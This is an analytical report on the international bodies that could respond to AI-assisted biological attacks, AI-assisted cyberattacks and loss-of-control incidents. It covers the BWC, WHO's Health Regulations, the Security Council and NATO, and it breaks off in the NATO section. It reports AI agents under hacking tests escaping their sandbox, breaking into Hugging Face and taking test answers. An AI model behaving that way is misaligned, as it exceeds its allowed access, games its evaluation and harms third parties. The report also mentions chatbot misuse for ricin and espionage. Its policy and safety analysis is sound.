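# International bodies engaged by biological, cyber and loss-of-control AI incidents

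## Three kinds of AI incident and what an international body can do about them

When an AI system contributes to serious harm across a border, the governments concerned have to decide which of several international bodies to turn to. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates responses to disease outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons. Under Article 5 of its treaty, NATO can treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. In 2015, UN members endorsed eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN Security Council can take up almost anything it considers a threat to peace.

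Governments designed these arrangements for hostile people, hostile states and natural disease. In the summer of 2026 they had to deal with a different kind of incident, in which AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, running programs and using websites) broke out of a test at one company and into the computers of another without anyone telling them to. A forum here means an international body with a standing procedure that a state can trigger after an incident. It is much less obvious which existing bodies could serve as a forum for such an event than for an attack.

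### The three incidents

In an AI-assisted biological attack, a person or a state releases a pathogen or a toxin after using an AI system for part of the work. In one plot that was stopped in time, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in 2025 on suspicion of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract ricin, a poison, from castor beans. An investigator told The New York Times that the suspect had turned to ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. It is unclear how much the chatbot helped. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the plotters generally ended up with crude toxin of very low purity.

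In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the attacker uses an AI system to find weaknesses in a network, write malicious code or run the intrusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign and had stepped in only at a few decision points.

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot reliably steer, constrain or stop it. On 21 July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such requests. The models found an unknown flaw in the software separating the test from the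 internet and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly.

Whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the same brief, uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter and requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident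 Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The breach does not meet either of the stricter definitions, because Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research reviewed the competing definitions and proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and of the highest severity, up to human extinction. The breach of July 2026 was probably a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition, people will raise false alarms over small events and also miss the early signs of large ones. The looser definition is more useful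 for choosing a forum, though, because a body that could act only after control was beyond recovery could do very little.

### Why it matters whether anyone meant it

Biological attacks and cyberattacks are both misuse, meaning harm that a person or state deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. International security rules mostly act on the attacker or the state behind them. The BWC binds states, so a complaint of a breach is made against a state. NATO's Article 5 applies only if there has been an armed attack. The UN cyber norms cover what states do to one another and what they let others do from their territory. If accusations, sanctions and collective defence work at all, it is because there is an adversary to name, punish or deter.

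A loss-of-control incident may have no adversary. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company wanted to attack Hugging Face or that a government asked it to, and sanctions cannot deter a research prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. Hugging Face needed information from the developer, help in cleaning up, and some assurance that it would not happen again the following week. Public health is the main field where the rules already cover incidents with no adversary. WHO's International Health Regulations, its binding rules on health emergencies that may cross borders, apply to an outbreak whatever its origin.

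Such incidents can have several causes. Many people attribute them to misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Stix and colleagues also count "pure malfunctions", in which a system fails without having any wrong goal, and they expect some of these to occur even if researchers solve the alignment problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes loss-of-control scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, including ones in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Investigators therefore have to establish that there was no human adversary, and cannot infer it from the fact that an AI agent carried out the actions.

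### What a state might want from an international body

An international body can do six things for a state after an incident: receive notification, establish the facts, attribute responsibility, give assistance, decide on collective measures and make rules. Few bodies do all six, and one that is good at receiving notifications may be useless for deciding on collective measures.

Notification requires somebody who knows whom to tell and has a duty to tell them. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had notified UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN's trade agency, of activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD is not a reporting centre for AI accidents, and it heard about the activity because it was a target. It then called for mandatory reporting, as described in Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). The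 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief gives a reason to collect notifications in one place: AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

An international body needs access to evidence to establish the facts, and most of the evidence about AI incidents is on private companies' computers. The UN panel's brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said in July that it was working on this outside assessment with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, and that the two groups would publish the terms of their engagement. This arrangement may well produce good work, but it depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A state investigating a less willing company would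 need a right of access.

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident and which state, if any, is responsible. With an AI agent, this involves several separate questions: which model it was, who was running it, whether they intended the result, and whether their government bears any responsibility. Answering one may not help much with the others. For example, a laboratory can identify the model with certainty without knowing whether the person running it was careless or malicious.

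In the first week, victims probably care most about assistance. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts how they switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. A company with fewer engineers and processors might have been unable to do this. Gruetzemacher finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and distinguishes response, for cases where people can still regain control at great cost, from resilience, which means preparing for cases where they could not.

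Collective measures are actions states take together against whoever is responsible or to contain the danger, such as sanctions, a joint military response or an order to shut something down. Rule-making comes later and is slower, and it is the only one of the six that does not need a particular incident. It can also happen without collective measures, because states that will never agree on who was to blame may still agree on a duty to report future incidents.

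### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has the widest powers over collective measures. The UN Charter gives it primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any UN member or the Secretary-General can bring a dispute or a dangerous situation to the Council. The Council may investigate any situation that could lead to international friction and recommend ways to settle it.

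The Security Council's binding powers come mainly from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as economic sanctions or the cutting of communications, and if it judges those inadequate, it can authorise military action. All UN members must comply with its decisions.

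A "threat to the peace" need not involve an enemy. In 2014 the Security Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had started it on purpose. It ordered no Chapter VII measures. A dangerous AI system that nobody meant to let loose could also qualify as such a threat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leans towards this view. It suggests that safety may no longer depend only on how AI companies govern themselves, and may also be starting to concern states' collective security.

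The obstacle is the veto. A Security Council decision on substance needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, though an abstention does not block it. In practice, a permanent member can usually veto an investigation as well as sanctions. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but states have rarely observed that rule, and it does not cover Chapter VII. Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, both permanent members, so the governments best placed to supervise those companies can also stop the Council from acting against them.

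The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council can discuss far more issues than it can decide. In September 2026 it heard the heads of AI companies on loss-of-control risk (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). At the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing of the most advanced AI. Such a hearing gives the subject standing but does not oblige anyone to act.

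### The first days, when nobody knows what it is

All of the above assumes that a government knows which kind of incident it faces. Hugging Face did not know when, on 16 July 2026, it disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Its staff had reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events and knew which credentials the agent had touched, but not which model was behind it. They thought it might be a commercial model with its protections broken or a downloadable one with none. They took the intrusion for the work of an attacker, fixed the flaws and reported it to the police.

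This reading was reasonable, because the incident involved a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and an operation run through public web services, all of which are typical of human intruders. The press read it the same way. On 20 July, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) still reported a cyberattack powered by an AI agent. The public explanation came the next day, five days after the first public notice, when OpenAI identified its own models as the cause (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The scope took longer to establish. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services, and by September the UN panel was dating the agents' misbehaviour back to May.

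Those five days should worry anyone designing a forum for two reasons. First, the public explanation came from the developer. Hugging Face had an unusually detailed record of the intrusion but could not identify the model from it, so the breach might have remained an unsolved cyberattack for much longer if OpenAI had stayed silent. Second, if the victim had been a defence ministry in a dispute with a neighbouring country, it might have spent those five days suspecting that country. Even after OpenAI knew the cause, it described the event as an "unprecedented cyber incident".

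The cause of a disease outbreak can take even longer to identify. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among the kitchen staff, and investigators took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate. If the attackers had used a chatbot, investigators would probably have discovered that last, by searching the attackers' computers.

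The visible harm will therefore tend to determine which body is engaged first. When people fall sick, doctors respond first, then a health ministry, then WHO. When a network is breached, a security team responds first, then the police, then perhaps a national cyber agency and its allies. Neither response starts from what the AI system did or why. Some incidents also cause no visible harm. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The warning came from the company's monitoring of its own users, and there was no outbreak for a health ministry to notice.

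In a biological or cyber incident, the visible harm brings in people with a relevant mandate, even if they first assume the wrong cause. In a loss of control, it may bring in the wrong people, and no established body exists to take over the case afterwards. People cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI because it has its own technical staff and rights of access that states have accepted in advance. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check, through inspections, that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Does the lack of an established body for loss of control lead to calls for a similar agency, and do those calls lead to its creation?

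## What the treaties provide for a biological attack

The BWC has no equivalent of the IAEA to verify compliance, so a state that suspects an attack has to combine several arrangements written for different purposes. The BWC defines the offence and lets states file complaints against each other. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate whether someone used a biological weapon. WHO's International Health Regulations cover the outbreak itself, and are the only one of these arrangements to set deadlines in hours.

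### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has fifteen articles, and nearly every state has joined it. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives a total of 189 parties. Under Article I, they agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list banned agents, because the same bacteria can be used to make vaccines or weapons. For example, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to spray on a city.

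The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, so it applies whether or not AI was used. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" (treaty text hosted by NTI, an American security nonprofit). A pathogen designed with an AI model for use as a weapon is as illegal as one taken from a sick cow for the same purpose. At review conferences, held roughly every five years, the parties have agreed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments.

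A general-purpose chatbot is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed for hostile use. A company that carelessly releases a model capable of helping poisoners therefore does not obviously do anything that Article I forbids.

Article IV requires every party to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In practice this means criminal law, laboratory security and export controls. One could reasonably argue that the duty to "prevent" now requires governments to regulate AI models that give real help with weapons. But each government decides for itself which measures are necessary, and no treaty body can overrule it.

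The next three articles matter after something has gone wrong. Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem connected with the treaty. Review conferences have turned this into a procedure that lets any party call a formal meeting of all the parties, present its accusations and hear the reply. The meeting decides by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding against itself.

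Article VI allows a party that finds another party in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, and the complaint should include all possible evidence. Every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council then starts, but any permanent member of the Council can veto such an investigation. The treaty does not expressly oblige states to cooperate with any other investigation.

Under Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention, member states must help a member that asks for assistance if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed it to danger. That decision is political and may take weeks or never come. The duty to help also depends on a "violation of the Convention", and on a strict reading a lone terrorist cannot violate a treaty between states. Review conferences have encouraged states to send emergency help before the Council decides.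 Up to 2024, no state had invoked the article, according to the Wikipedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*.

The BWC has no inspectors, laboratories or duty officer. The handful of staff at its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, organise meetings and collect parties' annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks. Negotiators tried to add a verification system and gave up in 2001. A state can still trigger the procedures in Articles V and VI, so the BWC counts as a forum, but other states must provide any response that follows.

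The treaties cover poisons of biological origin better than they cover pathogens. Ricin, which the suspect in Gujarat was allegedly trying to extract, is a toxin under the BWC and also a listed chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which states created in 1997 to implement the second treaty, has a standing inspectorate. A government could call on those inspectors if someone poisoned its citizens with ricin, but not if it faced plague or smallpox.

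### Attackers who do not work for a state

The BWC applies to private attackers only indirectly. Only states are parties to it, so each state must make such attacks a crime and enforce the law. If a state has done this properly and an attack still succeeds, other states have no clear ground for complaint. They would have one if the authorities had known about the plot and done nothing.

Many states never passed the necessary laws, and a few stayed outside the treaty. The Security Council addressed both problems in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under the resolution, states must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons. They must also secure sensitive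 materials and control their export.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity that is not acting under the lawful authority of a state, which covers both a terrorist using a chatbot and a company. The "related materials" that states must control include technology that could be used to design a biological weapon, provided that a treaty, an international export-control arrangement or a national control list already covers it. The resolution therefore probably does not cover unlisted AI models, but a government could arguably bring certain models within it by adding them to its control list.

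Resolution 1540 sets out what states must do before an attack. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports on their laws and matches states that need help with those that offer it. The committee does not investigate attacks or prosecute anyone. After an attack, the resolution mainly gives other governments a standard for judging whether the attacker's home state had met its obligations.

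### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The Secretary-General's Mechanism is the only international procedure states have for establishing whether a biological attack took place. The UN General Assembly formally established it in 1987 with Resolution 42/37C. Any UN member can ask for an investigation if it presents sufficiently convincing evidence that an attack may have happened, and the Secretary-General decides whether to launch one. PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, points out that this doesn't require a Security Council vote. That is a great advantage over Article VI for a victim whose attacker has an ally among the Council's permanent members.

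The Mechanism has no permanent investigators. It draws on a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by UN members, who work under guidelines the General Assembly endorsed in 1990, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Qualified experts can join the team in the field, while expert consultants only give advice. The Mechanism's newsletter, UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), lists 649 qualified experts and 102 laboratories on the roster in July 2026, and a support team of five UN staff.

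When the Secretary-General launches an investigation, the UN chooses a team from the roster, briefs and equips it, and negotiates its access. The team interviews patients and doctors, collects samples and documents, and sends samples to laboratories on the list. It then reports on whether the evidence supports the allegation.

The investigation team needs a state's consent to enter its territory. A General Assembly resolution does not oblige a state to admit the team, and the duty to cooperate in Article VI of the BWC applies only to investigations by the Security Council. A victim state that requests an investigation will normally let the team in. If the attacker made the pathogen in another country, that country can refuse, and the team then has to rely on what it can gather elsewhere. The Mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons, so the team cannot investigate a suspicious laboratory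 unless it is connected to an attack.

The team can examine a bacterium, but it has no established method for finding out what an AI model contributed to an attack, and no right to the developer's records. Experts last revised the biological appendices to the guidelines after two meetings in 2007, long before people could ask chatbots for laboratory advice.

### The International Health Regulations

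The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, by the count in WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), a figure from before the United States left WHO. They operate on a simple principle: the state where something unusual happens must tell WHO quickly, whether or not it knows the cause. "Disease" in the Regulations means any illness that could significantly harm people, irrespective of origin or source, so it includes deliberate infection and poisoning. The current text comes with WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) and sets these time limits:

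| Time allowed | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | National health authorities | Assess a report of an urgent event |
| 24 hours after the assessment | The state where the event is happening | Notify WHO, if the event passes the test in Annex 2 |
| 24 hours | A state that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller | Inform WHO, as far as practicable |
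| 24 hours | A state that WHO has asked about a report from elsewhere | Reply with the information it has |
| 48 hours | WHO's Director-General and the affected state | Try to agree whether there is an international emergency |

Health officials use Annex 2 to decide whether an event requires notification. Four diseases always do: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. Any other event requires notification if it meets at least two of four criteria: a serious public health impact, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

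The test works fairly well for an attack. Suppose someone poisons food in a restaurant with ricin and thirty people fall gravely ill. Ricin does not pass from person to person, so the risk of international spread is probably low. But the event is serious and unusual, and the state must notify WHO on those two grounds alone. Officials do not need to know whether the poisoning was deliberate or involved AI.

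Article 7 also requires governments to give WHO all relevant public health information about an unexpected or unusual event, again irrespective of its origin. The words "public health" limit this duty considerably. Laboratory results and case numbers clearly qualify. An intelligence report or a record of the attacker's conversations with a chatbot probably does not, so a government could withhold either and still comply fully.

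WHO may take account of reports from sources other than the affected government, including, in principle, an AI company that had noticed a user planning an attack. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it. If that state refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies this. Under the older wording, it merely "may" do so.

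The Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He or she consults the affected state and asks a committee of outside experts for its views. If the state still disagrees after 48 hours, the committee considers the matter anyway, and the Director-General makes the final decision. No government can veto the decision, which is rare among the arrangements that apply to an attack.

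After WHO declares an emergency, it mostly gives advice. It recommends measures such as screening travellers, and the recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO offers expert teams, but cannot send them to a state without its agreement. A state that hides an outbreak faces no penalty under the Regulations. Disputes between states go to negotiation, or to arbitration if both have accepted it. The new committee that oversees implementation must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive".

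WHO's members created that committee in the amendments they adopted in June 2024, which have been in force for most states since 19 September 2025. The amendments also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and direct WHO to remove barriers to fair access to medicines and vaccines during an emergency. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and that requires rapid action across government. The new label seems to bring few additional powers, and its main effect is probably to make it harder for governments to dismiss an emergency as someone else's problem.

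### Two weeks after a release

Suppose someone releases plague bacteria in the main railway station of a capital city. The attacker prepared the bacteria in a second country, with advice from an AI model whose developer is in a third.

Nobody notices the attack on day 1. By day 4, several hospitals are treating people with severe pneumonia, and a laboratory identifies plague. No international body is involved yet. The health ministry has until day 6 to assess the reports and until day 7 to notify WHO, though a competent ministry would act much faster. Pneumonic plague does not trigger automatic notification, but officials must always assess it using the Annex 2 test, and an outbreak in a city with no history of plague would easily meet the criteria for notification.

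WHO may well hear of the outbreak from another country first. If a passenger from the station falls ill abroad on day 5, the country they are in should inform WHO by day 6, and WHO will then ask the attacked country for an explanation. Over the next few days WHO sends advice, offers a team and helps to find antibiotics. The Director-General consults the government, convenes the expert committee and could declare an international emergency by about day 10.

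Meanwhile, doctors trace the early cases to one place and one afternoon, and find no infected rats. This looks like a crime, so the police take over part of the inquiry. Article 6 of the Regulations requires WHO to tell the IAEA immediately if a notification involves radiation, but there is no equivalent agency for biological weapons. The Regulations also exclude law enforcement and security from their definition of a health measure. WHO has agreed with the UN to support an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism if asked, but a suspicious outbreak does not start an investigation by itself.

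The victim's government has to send the Secretary-General its evidence and ask for an investigation. If it does so on day 10, an arrival on day 14 would be quick, because the UN needs some days to select and equip a team. At about the same time, the government may demand consultations with the second country under Article V of the BWC, which take weeks to arrange. It may also go to the Security Council, but a complaint under Article VI makes sense only if the second country's government was in breach. At this point, nobody knows whether that government sponsored the attacker, ignored the attacker or was unaware of them.

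Suppose the police have seized the suspect's laptop and found the conversations with the AI model. The developer's records could show what the suspect asked, what the model answered and whether anyone else had asked for the same thing. The police can approach the developer through their counterparts in the third country, but a formal request for legal assistance often takes months. Given the circumstances, the developer might well hand over the records voluntarily, but no international body can require it to.

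Several jobs therefore remain undone at the end of the two weeks. Nobody has authority to enter the building where the attacker grew the bacteria unless the second country agrees. The UN team will report on whether someone used a weapon, but it cannot make a binding ruling on who is to blame. Nobody is responsible for determining whether the AI model made the attack possible or only saved the attacker time finding public information. Nobody has to warn other governments and AI developers that the model gave dangerous help, which is perhaps the most urgent omission, because a second attacker could be using the same model.

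This timetable is also optimistic. If an attacker chose a common disease, the attack could go unrecognised as deliberate for as long as the salad-bar poisonings in Oregon did. The health response would then go ahead more or less normally, but the security procedures would not start.

### The rules in late 2026

The health part of the system has lost its most powerful member, the United States. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January 2026 that the country's withdrawal from WHO was complete. A WHO official told Michigan Public (2026) that the remaining members would determine if and when the withdrawal took effect, whether or not the United States paid its dues. Brett Schaefer, of the American Enterprise Institute, answered that a sovereign country may leave when it likes. WHO (2026) said that the decision made both the United States and the world less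 safe.

For an AI-assisted attack, it matters more which rules the United States still accepts. It rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). A few other countries also rejected them, mainly to keep control of health security, according to South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries that considers the American decision misguided.

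It is unclear whether the United States must still notify WHO of an outbreak under the older version of the Regulations. Non-members of WHO can be parties to the Regulations and can leave them on six months' notice, but the text does not expressly cover a state that joined as a member and then left WHO. The United States would probably want to share information about a plague attack in Chicago anyway, if only to get other countries' help in tracing passengers. A legal duty would matter more if the news were embarrassing, for example if the pathogen came from an American laboratory.

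WHO also has to find other funding for its emergency work. China now pays the largest compulsory contributions, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). A smaller budget doesn't change WHO's legal powers, but it may well reduce the number of people it can deploy.

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Each state has to ratify it, whereas the amendments to the Regulations took effect automatically for states that did not object. Ratification cannot begin until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries that supply samples and genetic sequences of a dangerous pathogen want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and drugs.

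On 22 May 2026 WHO's members extended the talks on the annex by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In July African states and the European Union put forward competing designs. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep the pathogens and data and on when a manufacturer's obligations begin. In November the negotiators still hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

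In October 2026 the UN adopted a declaration on pandemics. 153 countries backed it, and the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026). The declaration creates no new duty to report or investigate an attack.

A working group of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been trying since 2023 to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification, help for victims and the review of new science. It is due to report to a review conference in 2027. After the group's session in August 2026, only five days of negotiation remained, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations had made progress on a mechanism to follow science and technology and report to the parties each year. They remained far apart on transfers of biological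 materials and equipment, which some states want to make easier and others want to keep the right to refuse.

The science mechanism is the most likely place for the BWC to deal with AI. The last review conference was in 2022, before most governments had thought much about chatbots and pathogens, so the parties have not yet agreed at that level on what AI means for their obligations. Researchers are pressing them to do so. In a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment. An annual report on such risks would give a government useful background after an attack, but it would not provide an investigator.

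On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain in the speech what the system would examine or who would run it. AI could plausibly compare states' annual declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images to identify laboratories that warrant questions.

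Verification is difficult mostly because legitimate laboratories need dangerous pathogens for vaccines and treatments, and because a laboratory violating the convention can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive, as the Wikipedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* notes. Analysis of public data cannot establish what a culture is for. That would still require an on-site inspection, which the BWC gives nobody the right to carry out.

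## What NATO and UN rules provide for a cyberattack

No treaty bans cyber weapons the way the BWC bans biological ones. If an intruder shuts down a country's hospitals or power grid, that country's government has to rely on the general law on the use of force, a set of voluntary norms and some treaties on ordinary crime. If the country belongs to NATO, its 31 allies also have a duty to help, but only once they agree that it has suffered an armed attack.

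### What the North Atlantic Treaty requires

The easiest first step for a NATO member after a cyberattack is to invoke Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which requires members to consult whenever any of them believes that its territorial integrity, political independence or security is under threat. The member does not have to prove who carried out the attack or show that the damage reached a particular level. Poland invoked the article in September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace. Consultation commits nobody to further action, but it lets the victim present its evidence to 31 other governments, some of which may have better intelligence on the attacker.

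Article 5 is far more demanding. If an armed attack occurs against a member in Europe or North America, all members treat it as an attack on themselves, and each must assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". *NATO's response to aggression*, by the American think tank CEPA, explains that the allies must first agree that an armed attack has occurred, and each then chooses its own response. In practice the allies reach that agreement by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, rather than by the vote CEPA describes, so a single reluctant government can hold up the decision.

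An ally may decide that the necessary action is to send engineers, share intelligence or impose sanctions, because the treaty does not make a military response automatic. Article 11 lets members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes, so a government that needs its parliament's approval to go to war still needs it after an Article 5 decision. An ally that did nothing would be in breach, but the treaty provides no court to rule on the matter.

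NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council decided the next day that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed the decision on 2 October, after American officials had shown the allies that it had. The measures that followed included more intelligence sharing, overflight rights and surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies. The United States began the war in Afghanistan with a few chosen allies, outside NATO's command. Attribution took three weeks, and it could easily take longer for a cyberattack.

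The treaty's geographical limits are hard to apply to computer networks. Article 6 also covers members' forces, ships and aircraft in certain areas, but it was written in 1949 and does not mention data. If an attacker wiped a French ministry's records at a data centre in Singapore, the allies would probably focus on the harm in France, not the location of the machines, but they have no rule that settles the question.

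### When a cyberattack is an armed attack

Article 5 relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or together, if an armed attack occurs. They don't need the Security Council's permission first, but they must immediately report what they do to the Council. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, which may take a long time because any permanent member can veto them. Article 51 lets states help each other even if they belong to no alliance, and NATO membership makes that help a duty.

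The UN Charter does not define an armed attack. Most lawyers use a test from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which ruled in 1986 on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser uses such as a frontier incident. It also held that other states may use force on a victim's behalf only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. Any force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

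The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies this test to cyber operations. The group agreed that an operation qualifies if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or does significant damage to property. Espionage, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services do not qualify. The lawyers could not agree about operations that do enormous harm without physical damage, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange. The manual is not legally binding, and some governments go further. France, for example, has said that considerable economic damage could be enough.

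In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on its border, Ukraine suffered a fairly clear case of a cyberattack below the threshold of an armed attack. Attackers defaced dozens of government websites and planted a program that destroyed data at several agencies. Government offices lost services, but the attack did not kill anyone or wreck any heavy equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy* describes such attacks as damaging but below the level of an armed attack. Had the target been a NATO member, its allies could have consulted, sent help and imposed sanctions, but they would have had no legal ground for using force.

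Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at destructive speeds and probably ruined about a thousand of them. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither has officially said so. The damage resembled that of a small act of sabotage with explosives, but it was confined to one plant and nobody is known to have died. The Tallinn Manual reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack.

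If Stuxnet is a borderline case, very few known cyberattacks come close to triggering the right to self-defence. An attack that cut off a city's power in midwinter and killed hundreds of people would be a clear case, but no such attack has happened yet.

The victim of a cyberattack that falls below the threshold of an armed attack can always expel diplomats or impose sanctions. It can also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop, such as disabling its servers. Countermeasures may not involve force. Governments disagree about whether a third state may take them on the victim's behalf. Estonia has argued that it may, and France that it may not. For most cyberattacks, this disagreement probably matters more than the meaning of Article 5.

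### NATO's position from Wales to Ankara

NATO formally brought cyberattacks under Article 5 at its 2014 summit in Wales. The *Wales Summit Declaration* recognised that they could harm modern societies as much as a conventional attack, and made cyber defence part of the core task of collective defence. The Council would decide case by case when to invoke Article 5. The declaration described NATO's fundamental responsibility as defending its own networks, and made each ally responsible for developing the means to protect its national networks.

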